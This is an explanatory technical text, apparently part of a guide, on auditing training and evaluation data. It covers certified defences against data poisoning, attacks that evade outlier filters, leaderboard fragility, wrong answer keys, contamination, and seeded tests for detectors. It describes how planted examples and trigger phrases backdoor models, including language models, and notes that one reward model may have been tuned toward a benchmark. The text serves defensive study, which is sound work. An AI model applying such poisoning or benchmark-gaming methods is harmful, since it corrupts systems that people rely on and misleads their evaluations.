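Suppose 51 models vote 36 to 15. Half the difference is 10.5, so the certificate covers ten changes. Even if ten partitions changed and all their models switched sides, the vote would be 26 to 25. An eleventh switch could reverse the result. The same reasoning applies to nearest neighbours, except that training examples vote instead of models.

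Relabelling an example counts as two changes, because its hash changes and it may move from one partition to another. The ten changes here therefore cover only five relabelled examples. A variant for wrong labels assigns examples to partitions by their inputs alone, so each relabelling counts as one change. It also lets every model train on all the inputs without their labels.

The last column of the table shows how many changes the method could certify for at least half of the test images, counting only images it classified correctly.

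| Dataset | Type of change | Models | Accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Added or removed examples | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | Added or removed examples | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed examples | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed examples | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Added or removed examples | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |

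More models allow a larger lead, but each model has less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced both accuracy and the certificate. Nine changes are also very few for a dataset of 50,000 images.

The customer-service company would have the same difficulty. Its specification allows for 300 planted examples, and guaranteeing that 300 additions would not change a prediction would require 601 models that all agreed. Each model would train on about 33 of the company's 20,000 examples. The company would also have to turn free-form answers into votes, for instance by recording only whether each model refused a harmful request.

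The proof works for any type of classifier if training is repeatable, which requires fixing the random seeds and the order of the examples. It applies only to the combined vote, so a single model trained on the whole dataset could be much easier to poison.

The same certificate covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger would not fool models trained without poison. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger cannot count the votes on inputs that contain it.

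*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) proves larger certificates than earlier work by using each example in several models, in a fixed pattern. Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a dataset of N examples can tolerate roughly N/n poisoned ones. With 50,000 examples and n = 500, that is about 100, give or take a constant factor, though n is usually unknown in practice. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is already close to the best possible defence.

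### Certificates for ordinary training

Some newer methods certify a single model trained in the usual way. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each parameter that contains every value it could reach after the allowed changes to the data. If every model within those ranges makes the same prediction for an input, none of the allowed changes can alter that prediction.

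Suppose training averages the gradients of ten examples at each step, every gradient is between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Replacing one example can change the average by at most 0.2 and the parameter by at most 0.02. After 100 steps, the range of possible parameter values must extend by 2 in either direction, or more if the shift also alters the gradients of the other examples. The ranges can become so wide that the method fails to certify a prediction that the replacements could not alter, although it never wrongly certifies one.

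*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. Its solution is the exact worst case, so it gives the most harmful change and proves that nothing worse is possible. So far, this has worked only for small, linear models. The result also applies only to one random seed and one order of the data, with each altered example in the place of the original.

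### Bounds for a whole dataset

A tester may care more about overall accuracy than about any single prediction. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate an approximate limit on how much any attack within a given budget can harm a classifier's overall performance. They consider a developer who removes outliers and then trains a classifier by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier fits the data. The attacker's budget is ε, the number of poisoned examples the attacker may add divided by the number of clean ones.

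For any choice of parameters θ, the trained model's average loss on clean data is at most about

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε × max ℓ(θ; x, y)

The sum covers the n clean examples, and the maximum covers every example that the outlier filter would accept. The bound holds because training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss cannot be higher than that of θ. The tester searches for the θ that gives the lowest bound.

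Suppose the average clean loss is 0.03, the worst example that could pass the filter has a loss of 2, and the attacker can add 3% poison. The bound is then 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09. With the loss used in the experiments, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so at most about 9% of the answers can be wrong.

The bound is approximate and assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on the clean training data, and that the filter removes few important clean examples. It also requires a convex loss, one without separate low points where training could get stuck. Many linear classifiers meet this requirement, but neural networks generally do not.

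Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that knew the true average of each class and removed examples far from it. On handwritten ones and sevens (MNIST-1-7) and pictures of dogs and fish (Dogfish), no attack they tried caused more than 4% errors, even with 30% poison, and the certified limits were 7% and 10% respectively. But on film reviews from IMDB, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the task, which gave the attacker more ways to add harmful examples that passed the filter.

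A real filter has to estimate the class averages from data that may be poisoned. With up to 5% poison, the calculation could still certify the two image datasets. At 30%, the poison shifted the averages enough to weaken the filter, and the error rate on ones and sevens rose to 40%. The calculation requires clean data, so the paper recommends using it to compare defences on known datasets before deployment.

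### Attacks that get past outlier removal

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested linear classifiers with five common outlier filters. The existing attacks they tried all failed, but attacks designed to evade the filters succeeded. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error rate of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

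These filters measure how unusual each example is, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples. For instance, a filter that removes examples far from their neighbours may keep a group of poisoned examples that are close to one another.

The experiments show that a certain amount of damage is possible, but other attacks might do more. One of the new attacks had almost no effect on the handwritten ones and sevens, which agrees with the earlier bound. The same attack raised the error rate on dogs and fish from 1% to 8%.

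### Which datasets resist poisoning

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) try to explain these differences by measuring three distances along the direction that a linear classifier uses to separate two classes. Separation is the distance between the class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and room is the width of the range in which the attacker can place examples.

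For a simplified linear learner and data with one feature that follows a bell curve in each class, they prove exactly how much damage the best attack can do. For other data, they prove an upper bound on the damage, with the same form as Steinhardt and colleagues' bound. In both cases, datasets should resist poisoning better if the distance between the classes is large compared with the spread within each class and the room the attacker has to place poisoned examples.

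The table shows their results for a linear support vector machine with 3% poison. The increase in errors comes from the most successful of several attacks, with no outlier filter.

| Dataset | Error rate before | Increase (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
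| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A dataset can have a low error rate before poisoning and still be vulnerable. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary between the classes cut the original error rate to 0.2% but left the dataset just as vulnerable. The Adult dataset had the highest original error rate, but poisoning increased it by one of the smallest amounts.

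Suya and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on these real datasets is a correlation. They calculated the ratios using only test examples that the clean model classified correctly. When they used all the test examples, the ratios for Adult no longer tracked the increase in errors. A stronger attack could also cause more damage than the ones they tried.

Under one definition, a dataset is robust if poisoning raises the error rate by no more than roughly the share of poisoned examples. By that standard, a dataset of the digits 6 and 9 is robust, even though its error rate rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3.0%. Where errors could do serious harm, a tester may need a stricter standard.

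These measurements also cover only added examples. The Adult dataset resisted added poison, but models trained on it performed badly when SAVAGE created missing values in the data. Resistance to 3% added poison is therefore weak evidence that a dataset will resist other kinds of error.

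## Testing whether an evaluation set gives stable scores and rankings

Training on thousands of examples can average out a few wrong labels, but each wrong label in an evaluation set directly affects the score. If an entry in the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses a point, and a model that answers incorrectly may gain one. A few of these errors barely change the overall scores, but they can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

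### A lead of ten questions

Suppose that, according to the answer key, model A answers 850 of 1,000 test questions correctly and model B answers 840. A leads by ten questions, or one percentage point. If 3% of the key is wrong, it has 30 wrong entries, three times A's lead. How these errors affect the ranking depends on how each model answered those 30 questions.

If both models gave the true answer every time, each lost 30 points. Correcting the key raises their scores to 880 and 870, and A still leads by ten. The lead also stays the same whenever both models match the wrong key equally often and give the true answer equally often.

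Suppose that, on the 30 questions with a wrong key, A matched the key on 20 and gave the true answer on 10, while B matched the key on 5 and gave the true answer on 25. With a correct key, A loses 20 points and gains 10, for a score of 840. B loses 5 and gains 25, for a score of 860. The errors in the key therefore hid B's lead of 20 questions.

The dataset robustness r of this ranking is small. Changing an entry in the answer key from A's answer to B's reduces A's lead by two questions, so six such changes would put B ahead. Removing a question that only A got right reduces the lead by one, so it would take eleven removals to put B ahead.

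Chance could also explain the lead. If only A answered 60 of the questions correctly and only B answered another 50, A leads by 10 questions, but the standard error of that lead is about √110, or 10.5 questions. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for errors in the answer key.

The customer-service company has a similar problem. Its specification counts a rise of 5 percentage points on 200 neutral questions as a failure. That is only ten answers, so misjudging ten could create a false failure or hide a real one.

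### Removing the most influential votes

With a fixed answer key, a tester can find the decisive questions by counting. This is harder when a ranking comes from votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

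where θᵢ and θⱼ are the scores of models i and j. Removing one vote changes the scores of both models involved and, through their other opponents, the scores of the rest.

Trying every small set of votes would take far too long. Broderick and colleagues developed a shortcut, the approximate maximum influence perturbation, and Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, apply it to leaderboards. To test first place, the tester follows these steps:

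1. Give every vote a weight of 1 and calculate the scores. A weight of 0 would remove the vote.
2. Take the leader and its closest rival.
3. For each vote n, calculate its influence ψₙ, the rate at which the lead grows as the weight of that vote increases.
4. Select the votes with the largest positive influence, up to the chosen budget.
5. Remove them and calculate all the scores again.
6. If the leader is still ahead, repeat the test with the next closest rival.

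The influences come from a first-order approximation, which treats the lead as if it changed in a straight line with each weight. For a set S of removed votes, it predicts

new lead ≈ old lead − Σ ψₙ

where the sum covers the votes in S. Suppose the lead is 0.010 and the three largest influences are 0.006, 0.005 and 0.002. Removing the first two votes gives a predicted lead of −0.001, so the tester recalculates the scores without those two. Upsets tend to have the most influence, because a strong model's loss to a weak one contradicts its score more than a loss to an equal does.

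The method needs one ordinary calculation of the scores, a quick calculation for each vote, a sort, and one recalculation for each rival tested. With about 50,000 votes, Huang and colleagues checked both first place and the top five in under three minutes on a personal computer.

### How fragile public leaderboards are

The table shows how many votes Huang and colleagues had to remove to change the leader.

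| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

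On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the dataset, made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. In both votes, a user had preferred an answer from a much lower-ranked model. The votes are old and newer models have since overtaken the ones they covered, so the percentage doesn't apply to the current leaderboard.

Random removal affected the rankings much less. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 votes, the leader stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard in the table, the leader stayed in first place in every trial.

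Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models can share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Even in that ranking, removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, changed which models shared first place.

MT-bench's ranking was much more stable. It uses 80 questions designed to separate models on skills such as mathematics and reasoning, and Huang and colleagues think that these questions and the expert judges explain the difference. But MT-bench compares only six models, so its leader may simply have had a larger lead. On Chatbot Arena, leaving out every vote that involved the second-placed model raised the number of removals needed to change the leader from 2 to 38. Leaving out the models in second to fifth place raised it to 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes. Close competition therefore explains part of the fragility. Rankings can also be fragile without voters, since removing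 17 of 109,892 basketball results changed the top team in a similar ranking of the NBA.

Collecting more votes of the same kind may not make a ranking more stable. Broderick and colleagues found that standard errors shrink as a dataset grows, but sensitivity to losing a fixed share of the data may not. Huang and colleagues instead suggest choosing questions that separate the models better, asking voters how confident they are, and improving the quality of the votes. When a result is fragile, Broderick and colleagues recommend treating it as less likely to hold in other settings rather than discarding it. For a leaderboard, this could mean reporting the top two models as tied.

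### Why a reported change is certain but a pass is not

The check reports that removing two votes changes the leader only after it has removed them and recalculated the ranking exactly. The approximation only helps choose which votes to remove, so an error in it cannot produce a false alarm. Such a report therefore proves that r is at most 2.

A pass proves much less, because the approximation may have chosen the wrong votes. It adds up each vote's separate influence, so it can miss a group of votes that matter only when removed together. Suppose two extreme points pull a fitted line in the same direction. If only one is removed, the other holds the line in place, so each seems to have little effect, but removing both would move the line a long way. Statisticians call this masking. Removing the most influential point and recalculating before choosing the next can help, but Huang and colleagues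 did not try this.

The check is also limited to removed votes. Changing a vote can affect the ranking more than removing it, as in the example with models A and B, and an attacker can also add votes. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million changed the top ranks.

### Item response theory

The data-dropping check finds influential examples, whether or not they are wrong. To find wrong answer keys, a tester can use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, treat language models as the test-takers. The probability that a model with ability θ matches the key is

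P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On an ordinary question, c is the probability for the weakest models, who may be guessing, and d is the probability for the strongest.

Stronger models should match a correct answer key more often than weaker models do, but they may match a wrong key less often, as in this invented example.

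| Share of models that match the key | Weak | Average | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 70% | 92% | 99% |
| Hard question | 25% | 35% | 75% |
| Question with a wrong key | 35% | 15% | 2% |

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from questions on which better models generally did better, so that wrong keys would not distort the scale. They then fitted the formula to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. With d at 0, the formula describes a question that models get "wrong" more often as they become stronger. The score for a question is

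Δ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ measures how well the formula fits the models' answers (the average log-likelihood). A positive score flags the question. Estimating d freely worked less well because most estimates were almost exactly 1, which left little basis for ranking the questions.

They applied this to the answers of 114 models on seven public evaluation sets. The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions, and 81% of those had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 highest-scoring questions, leaving aside those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. But 3% of the unflagged questions is about 550, so the method probably found only a little over half of the faulty ones.

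Ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key is simpler and did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. A tester can also use fewer than 114 models, but precision falls. In the top 100, it was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7.

Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to decide which answer keys were wrong, after giving it other models' arguments on both sides. They did not have people check every question. If strong models make the same mistake, their answers will differ from a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may mark that key as wrong. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the 114 sets barely changed the ranking, but this does not rule out shared mistakes.

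A very hard question can also look as if it has a wrong answer key if weak models guess at random while strong ones choose the same tempting wrong answer. This is apparently why the method flagged 6 of 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions whose keys Land and Bikel assumed to be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to review a question before changing its key.

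Their manual review also found where the errors came from. Some developers had used mechanical rules, such as accepting any response that met a formatting requirement. Others had copied questions from older benchmarks along with the mistakes in their answer keys. A tester who finds a wrong answer in one benchmark's key should therefore look for the same question in others.

### A model that agrees with the wrong keys

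Some of the benchmarks test reward models, which score other models' answers, often during training. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the recorded answer on 78% of the preference questions that Land and Bikel's method had flagged, compared with 38% for other reward models.

Differences of this size could easily reverse the ranking in the 1,000-question example. If 30 answer keys were wrong, a model that matched 78% of them would gain about 23 points, and one that matched 38% would gain about 11. That 12-point difference is larger than the ten-point lead. If each question had only two options, correcting the keys would shift the gap by about 24 points, because a model would lose a point for each wrong key it had matched and gain a point for each one it hadn't.

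Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which may have included the benchmark questions. They may also have chosen training data or versions of the model that did well on the benchmark. Land and Bikel note that examining the answers alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### When hard images are mislabelled images

Developers often make a harder benchmark by keeping the examples that existing models get wrong. This also collects mislabelled examples, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which people have since relabelled. About 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 28% among images that one standard classifier got wrong and 61% among the 1,892 images that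 all 66 classifiers tested got wrong.

The share of wrong labels after such filtering is

w′ = w × c / f

where w is the share of wrong labels before filtering, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that remain, and f is the share of all images that remain. Here w is 11.1% and f is 3.8%, so c must be about 21%. By the same reasoning, only about 1.7% of correctly labelled images remained.

ImageNet-Hard is a published benchmark made in this way, and about half of its images come from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers. This method does not always produce so many label errors. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures after filtering, and one annotator judged 10% of a sample to be wrongly labelled, about the same as in ImageNet.

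Correcting the labels in the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard changed the scores less than the label error rate might suggest. When Guo accepted the new labels as well as the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this still gave credit for matching a wrong label. Accepting only the corrected labels, on images that contained an ImageNet class, raised the model's accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3%, because 26% of its former errors became correct and 13% of its formerly correct answers became errors.

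The ranking also changed little. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.93, so about 3.5% of the pairs of models swapped order. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places. Most of the errors therefore cancelled out, but a developer choosing between two neighbouring models could still have picked the wrong one.

An image that every model gets wrong lowers all their scores equally and cannot change their order. But if the label is wrong, a newer model may match it, or predict the correct class and still be marked wrong. A test can still be hard after its images are verified. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabelling projects had confirmed showed only the labelled class. Other models averaged 44% on these, compared with 22% on the full set before this filtering.

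AI judges were not a reliable substitute for relabelling. Guo counted an image as mislabelled if two frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both flagged it. This method found 40% of the wrong labels in a sample of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images, but only one of the 14 that the annotator found in ImageNet-A.

### Wrong preferences in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is a public collection of paired answers in which people recorded the one they preferred. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited its test set of 8,552 pairs by looking for preferences that contradict those in similar conversations. They showed a language model each pair by itself, then again with a similar pair and its recorded preference as an example. For each of the 15 most similar pairs, they measured

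shift = log P(recorded preference | pair and example) − log P(recorded preference | pair)

A very negative average shift means similar pairs make the recorded preference less plausible. A very positive shift can occur when the model initially rated the preference as extremely implausible. The researchers flagged the 450 pairs with the most extreme averages in either direction, after adjusting for how the averages varied among similar pairs.

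Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most. It judged 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs to be wrong. If 18.4% of the whole test set is wrong, it contains about 1,570 wrong preferences, and the method flagged only about 9% of them.

The number of confirmed errors depended heavily on how many models had to agree. Gemini alone confirmed 191, including some in the comparison pairs. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same cases, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38.

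Three other models disagreed with the recorded preference on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the pairs that Gemini had confirmed as errors. The benchmark may therefore penalise models for choosing the better answer. This evidence is weaker than human review, because models trained in similar ways may share preferences.

### Changing the questions

A tester can change each question in a known way and check whether the models' answers change as expected, instead of looking for errors in the answer key. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) did this with 1,000 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy of three small language models. Random guessing would score 25%.

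| Benchmark | Original | Question hidden | Correct option replaced by "No Answer" | Wrong options replaced by city names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% | 40.8% | 99.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% | 32.4% | 99.1% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% | 36.5% | 98.5% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% | 17.1% | 98.6% |

Hiding the question tests whether models can pick the correct answer from the options alone. On HellaSwag, the models still scored 58%, so they could often identify the answer this way. When "No Answer" replaced the correct option, the models usually chose one of the remaining wrong options. A high score on the original questions may therefore partly reflect choosing the most plausible option without knowing that it is right.

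Almost any question should be easy when its wrong options are replaced with city names, so the few that models still get wrong are worth checking. Song and Park reviewed 30 such questions and found that the replacement itself had caused 21 of the failures. For example, if a question asks which option is *not* a mammal, every city is a correct answer. The other nine questions had possible faults, including three with wrong answer keys and one in which a file conversion had turned fractions into dates.

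To measure recall, they compared their results with MMLU-Redux, in which experts had re-examined questions from MMLU. The two sets shared 373 questions, nine of which the experts had found faulty. The city-name test flagged two questions, both faulty, for a recall of 0.22. Adding a language-model judge raised the recall to 0.44, but only four of the 11 flagged questions were faulty. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only nine faulty questions. The 95% interval for the recall of 0.44 runs from about 0.14 to 0.79.

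A tester can check whether a ranking is stable by rewording the questions without changing their meaning, scoring all the models again, and seeing whether their order stays the same. Someone has to confirm that each reworded question still has the same answer, or a careless change could be mistaken for an unstable model. Even meaningless changes can affect scores. Song and Park added a meaningless score, such as "(Score: 10/10)", to every question, and changing the number shifted a model's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. That shift is small, but it is larger than the one-point lead in the earlier example.

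### Comparing the audits

Some audits' flags are more informative than others. The table's recall figures for the first three audits are rough estimates from the published rates.

| Audit | Flagged | Faulty among flagged | Comparison rate | Recall | Who judged the faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bikel, seven benchmarks | 874 of 19,164 | 81% | 3% of unflagged | About 56% | GPT-5.4 |
| Guo, images all 66 classifiers got wrong | 1,892 of 50,000 | 61% | 11.1% of all | About 21% | People |
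| Song and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 450 of 8,552 | 31.5% | 18.4% of random pairs | About 9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Song and Park, city names and judge | 11 of 373 | 36% | 2.4% of all | 44% | Experts |

The methods can't be ranked fairly from these numbers, because the datasets, judges and definitions of a fault all differ. Item response theory also had the advantage of using answers from many models of very different ability. But every method missed a large share of the faults, so an evaluation set with few flagged items may still contain enough errors to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

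### Overlap with training data

Even an evaluation set with a perfect answer key gives misleading scores if some models have already seen its questions in training. Developers rarely publish all their training data, so a tester often can't search it for the test questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) instead searches the web for each question together with its answer. A language model then judges whether the results contain the question itself, not just the relevant fact.

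The software found online matches for 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The true share is probably higher. On questions that people had also looked up by hand, 86% of the software's matches were right, but its scores imply that it missed over 40% of the questions that were online. A question that is online may not be in a given model's training data, but a model that can search the web could find it during the test.

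Models tended to score higher on the questions the software found. This can change their ranking if one model has seen more of those questions than another, or benefited more from seeing them. A tester can compare the gap between two models' scores on questions that are online with the gap on questions that aren't. A much larger gap on the online questions suggests that one model has memorised some of them, though they may also cover subjects that the model knows better.

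A model that is good at a subject should reject wrong answers, so ability does not easily explain frequent agreement with wrong answer keys. The Skywork reward model's high score on questions with wrong keys is therefore more suspicious than a high score on questions with correct keys.

### Repairs that add new faults

Testers who find faulty questions may want to remove or rewrite them. Balepur and colleagues checked 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that teachers use for writing multiple-choice questions, such as having exactly one right answer and plausible wrong ones. Discarding questions that broke the rules changed the ranking of models more than discarding questions at random did.

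In their review *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, Moore and Diana (2026) point out that if results change after badly written questions are removed, this does not prove the writing faults caused the change. The remaining questions may cover different subjects or be easier. Correcting the faulty questions instead, and scoring every model on both versions, would give better evidence.

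Rewriting test questions can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, for which a language model wrote extra options that were meant to be wrong. Balepur and colleagues found that these options lowered accuracy as intended, but some were implausible and others were correct. A model can then lose a point for choosing a correct answer that isn't in the key.

They also had language models rewrite TruthfulQA questions, using the detected faults as feedback. The share of questions with at least two faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. Even a well-written rewrite can change what a question tests. Moore and Diana describe a study in which experts judged 17 of 20 rewritten economics questions free of writing faults, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

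Automated checks can make a repaired dataset look better than it is. One tool in Moore and Diana's review was right in 94.1% of its decisions about whether a question broke a rule. But most questions broke few rules, so a tool that never reported a fault would have been right 93.1% of the time. Moore and Diana recommend keeping the original and repaired versions of each question and asking reviewers who don't know which is which whether the repair removed the intended fault without adding another.

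## Checking the checks and acting on the results

When a check finds nothing, the dataset may be clean, or the check may be unable to detect what is wrong with it. To judge which is more likely, a tester needs to know how often the check finds a fault that is present. The tester can calculate this rate for reading examples by hand, provided the reader recognises the faults, but has to measure it for a detector.

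### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, in a corpus of 10 million. If somebody reads m documents chosen at random, the chance of reading at least one planted document is

P = 1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)ᵐ

Reading 10,000 documents gives about a 22% chance of finding at least one planted document. A 95% chance requires reading about 120,000, which at one a minute would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. If the reader recognises only half of the planted documents, the chance of finding one among 10,000 falls to 12%.

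A clean random sample also gives an upper bound on how common bad examples are likely to be. If a share p of the dataset is bad, the chance of seeing no bad examples in a random sample of m is (1 − p)ᵐ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m. Finding no bad examples among 3,000 randomly sampled examples gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In a corpus of 10 million documents, 0.1% would be 10,000 bad documents, 40 times as many as the attacker planted.

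Reading by hand is more useful for small datasets. If 250 of 50,000 fine-tuning examples are planted, reading 600 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Knowing where the poison could have entered helps even more. If 300 of the imaginary customer-service company's 20,000 examples were planted, it would have to read about 200 from the whole dataset for a 95% chance. But all 300 would be among the 3,000 customer submissions, and reading 29 of those gives the same chance.

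### When most alarms are false

A detector can examine all 10 million documents. If its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%, it flags 225 of the 250 planted documents and about 100,000 clean ones. Its precision is then about 0.2%, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 flagged documents would expect to find about two planted ones. For half of the flagged documents to be planted, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.002%, or one clean document in 44,000.

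Low precision matters less if the team only wants to delete suspicious documents. Deleting everything flagged would remove 1% of the corpus and leave 25 planted documents. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 planted documents were too few for the attack to work. But the same flags would be almost worthless as evidence that a particular contributor had planted something.

On 50,000 fine-tuning examples with 250 planted, the same detector would flag 225 planted examples and about 500 clean ones. Its precision would be 31%, and a team could review every flag by hand.

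Running a second detector on the flagged documents can also raise precision. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 203 planted and 1,000 clean documents in the large corpus would still be flagged, giving a precision of 17%. Independence is doubtful, though, because two methods that look for unusual text will probably flag many of the same harmless documents.

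### Seeded tests

A seeded test measures a detector's recall by adding known bad examples to a copy of the dataset:

1. Create, say, 200 bad examples of a kind named in the specification.
2. Mix them into the copy at random, without telling the person who sets the detector's threshold which they are.
3. Run the detector with the settings planned for the real dataset.
4. Count how many of the 200 it flags, then discard the copy.

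If the detector finds 170 of 200, its measured recall is 85%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%. Finding 17 of 20 would also give 85%, but with a wider interval, from about 64% to 95%.

The share of added examples that the detector finds can help estimate how many planted examples it missed in the real dataset. If it finds 85% of the added examples and reviewers confirm 17 of its flags in the real dataset as planted, the total is probably about 17/0.85 = 20, so about three remain. This estimate assumes that the real planted examples are as easy to find as the added ones.

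That assumption can be badly wrong, because recall depends on the kind of example. PKAD did well on texts with obvious triggers, while the filters that Furukawa and Oprea tested missed most of the plausible ones. A team that adds only obvious triggers could therefore greatly overestimate its recall. The customer-service company should run one seeded test with harmful requests that contain an added phrase and another with answers that subtly favour the supplier, and report the two results separately.

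The interval also treats each added example as an independent test. If all 200 come from one template, the detector may find nearly all of them or nearly none, and the result is little evidence of how it would do on other templates. Real planted examples often resemble each other too, so a detector with 85% recall may catch almost all of one attack and almost none of another.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures work less well when there are few planted examples, so a test with 200 may overstate how well these methods would find 20. The tester should repeat the test with as few examples as a real attack might use.

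### Responding to a finding

A wrong label may be an isolated mistake, but someone who planted one example probably planted others. It can be hard to tell a mistake from poison, and the Alan Turing Institute notes that it is also hard to tell whether an unusual example is poison or a legitimate rarity. A pattern is stronger evidence than a single example. If ten submissions from one account contain the same odd phrase and the same wrong answer, they are unlikely to be accidental.

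| Response | When it fits | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the flagged examples | Reviewers have confirmed a clearly defined group | Loses some good examples and leaves any that the check missed |
| Correct the labels | The inputs are useful but the answers are wrong | Takes reviewers' time and doesn't help if planted examples have correct labels |
| Quarantine a source | The planted examples come from one contributor or supplier | Loses the good examples from that source |
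| Train on partitions and let the models vote | The team needs the data but can't trust it | Requires many models and usually lowers accuracy |
| Stop | A trial run fails and nobody knows why | Delays the project and may require new data |

A filter can remove a large part of a small group even when it removes little of the dataset. Suppose 500 of 50,000 customer questions are in a regional dialect, and a filter flags 1,000 questions for removal, including 150 in the dialect. Deleting them would remove 2% of the dataset but 30% of the dialect questions. The tester should therefore compare removal rates between groups and ask somebody who knows the dialect to review the flagged dialect questions before deleting them.

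The few planted examples that a filter misses can be enough for an attack to work, as happened in one *TraceGuard* experiment. After removing examples, the team therefore needs to repeat the trial run and measure the behaviour it was worried about.

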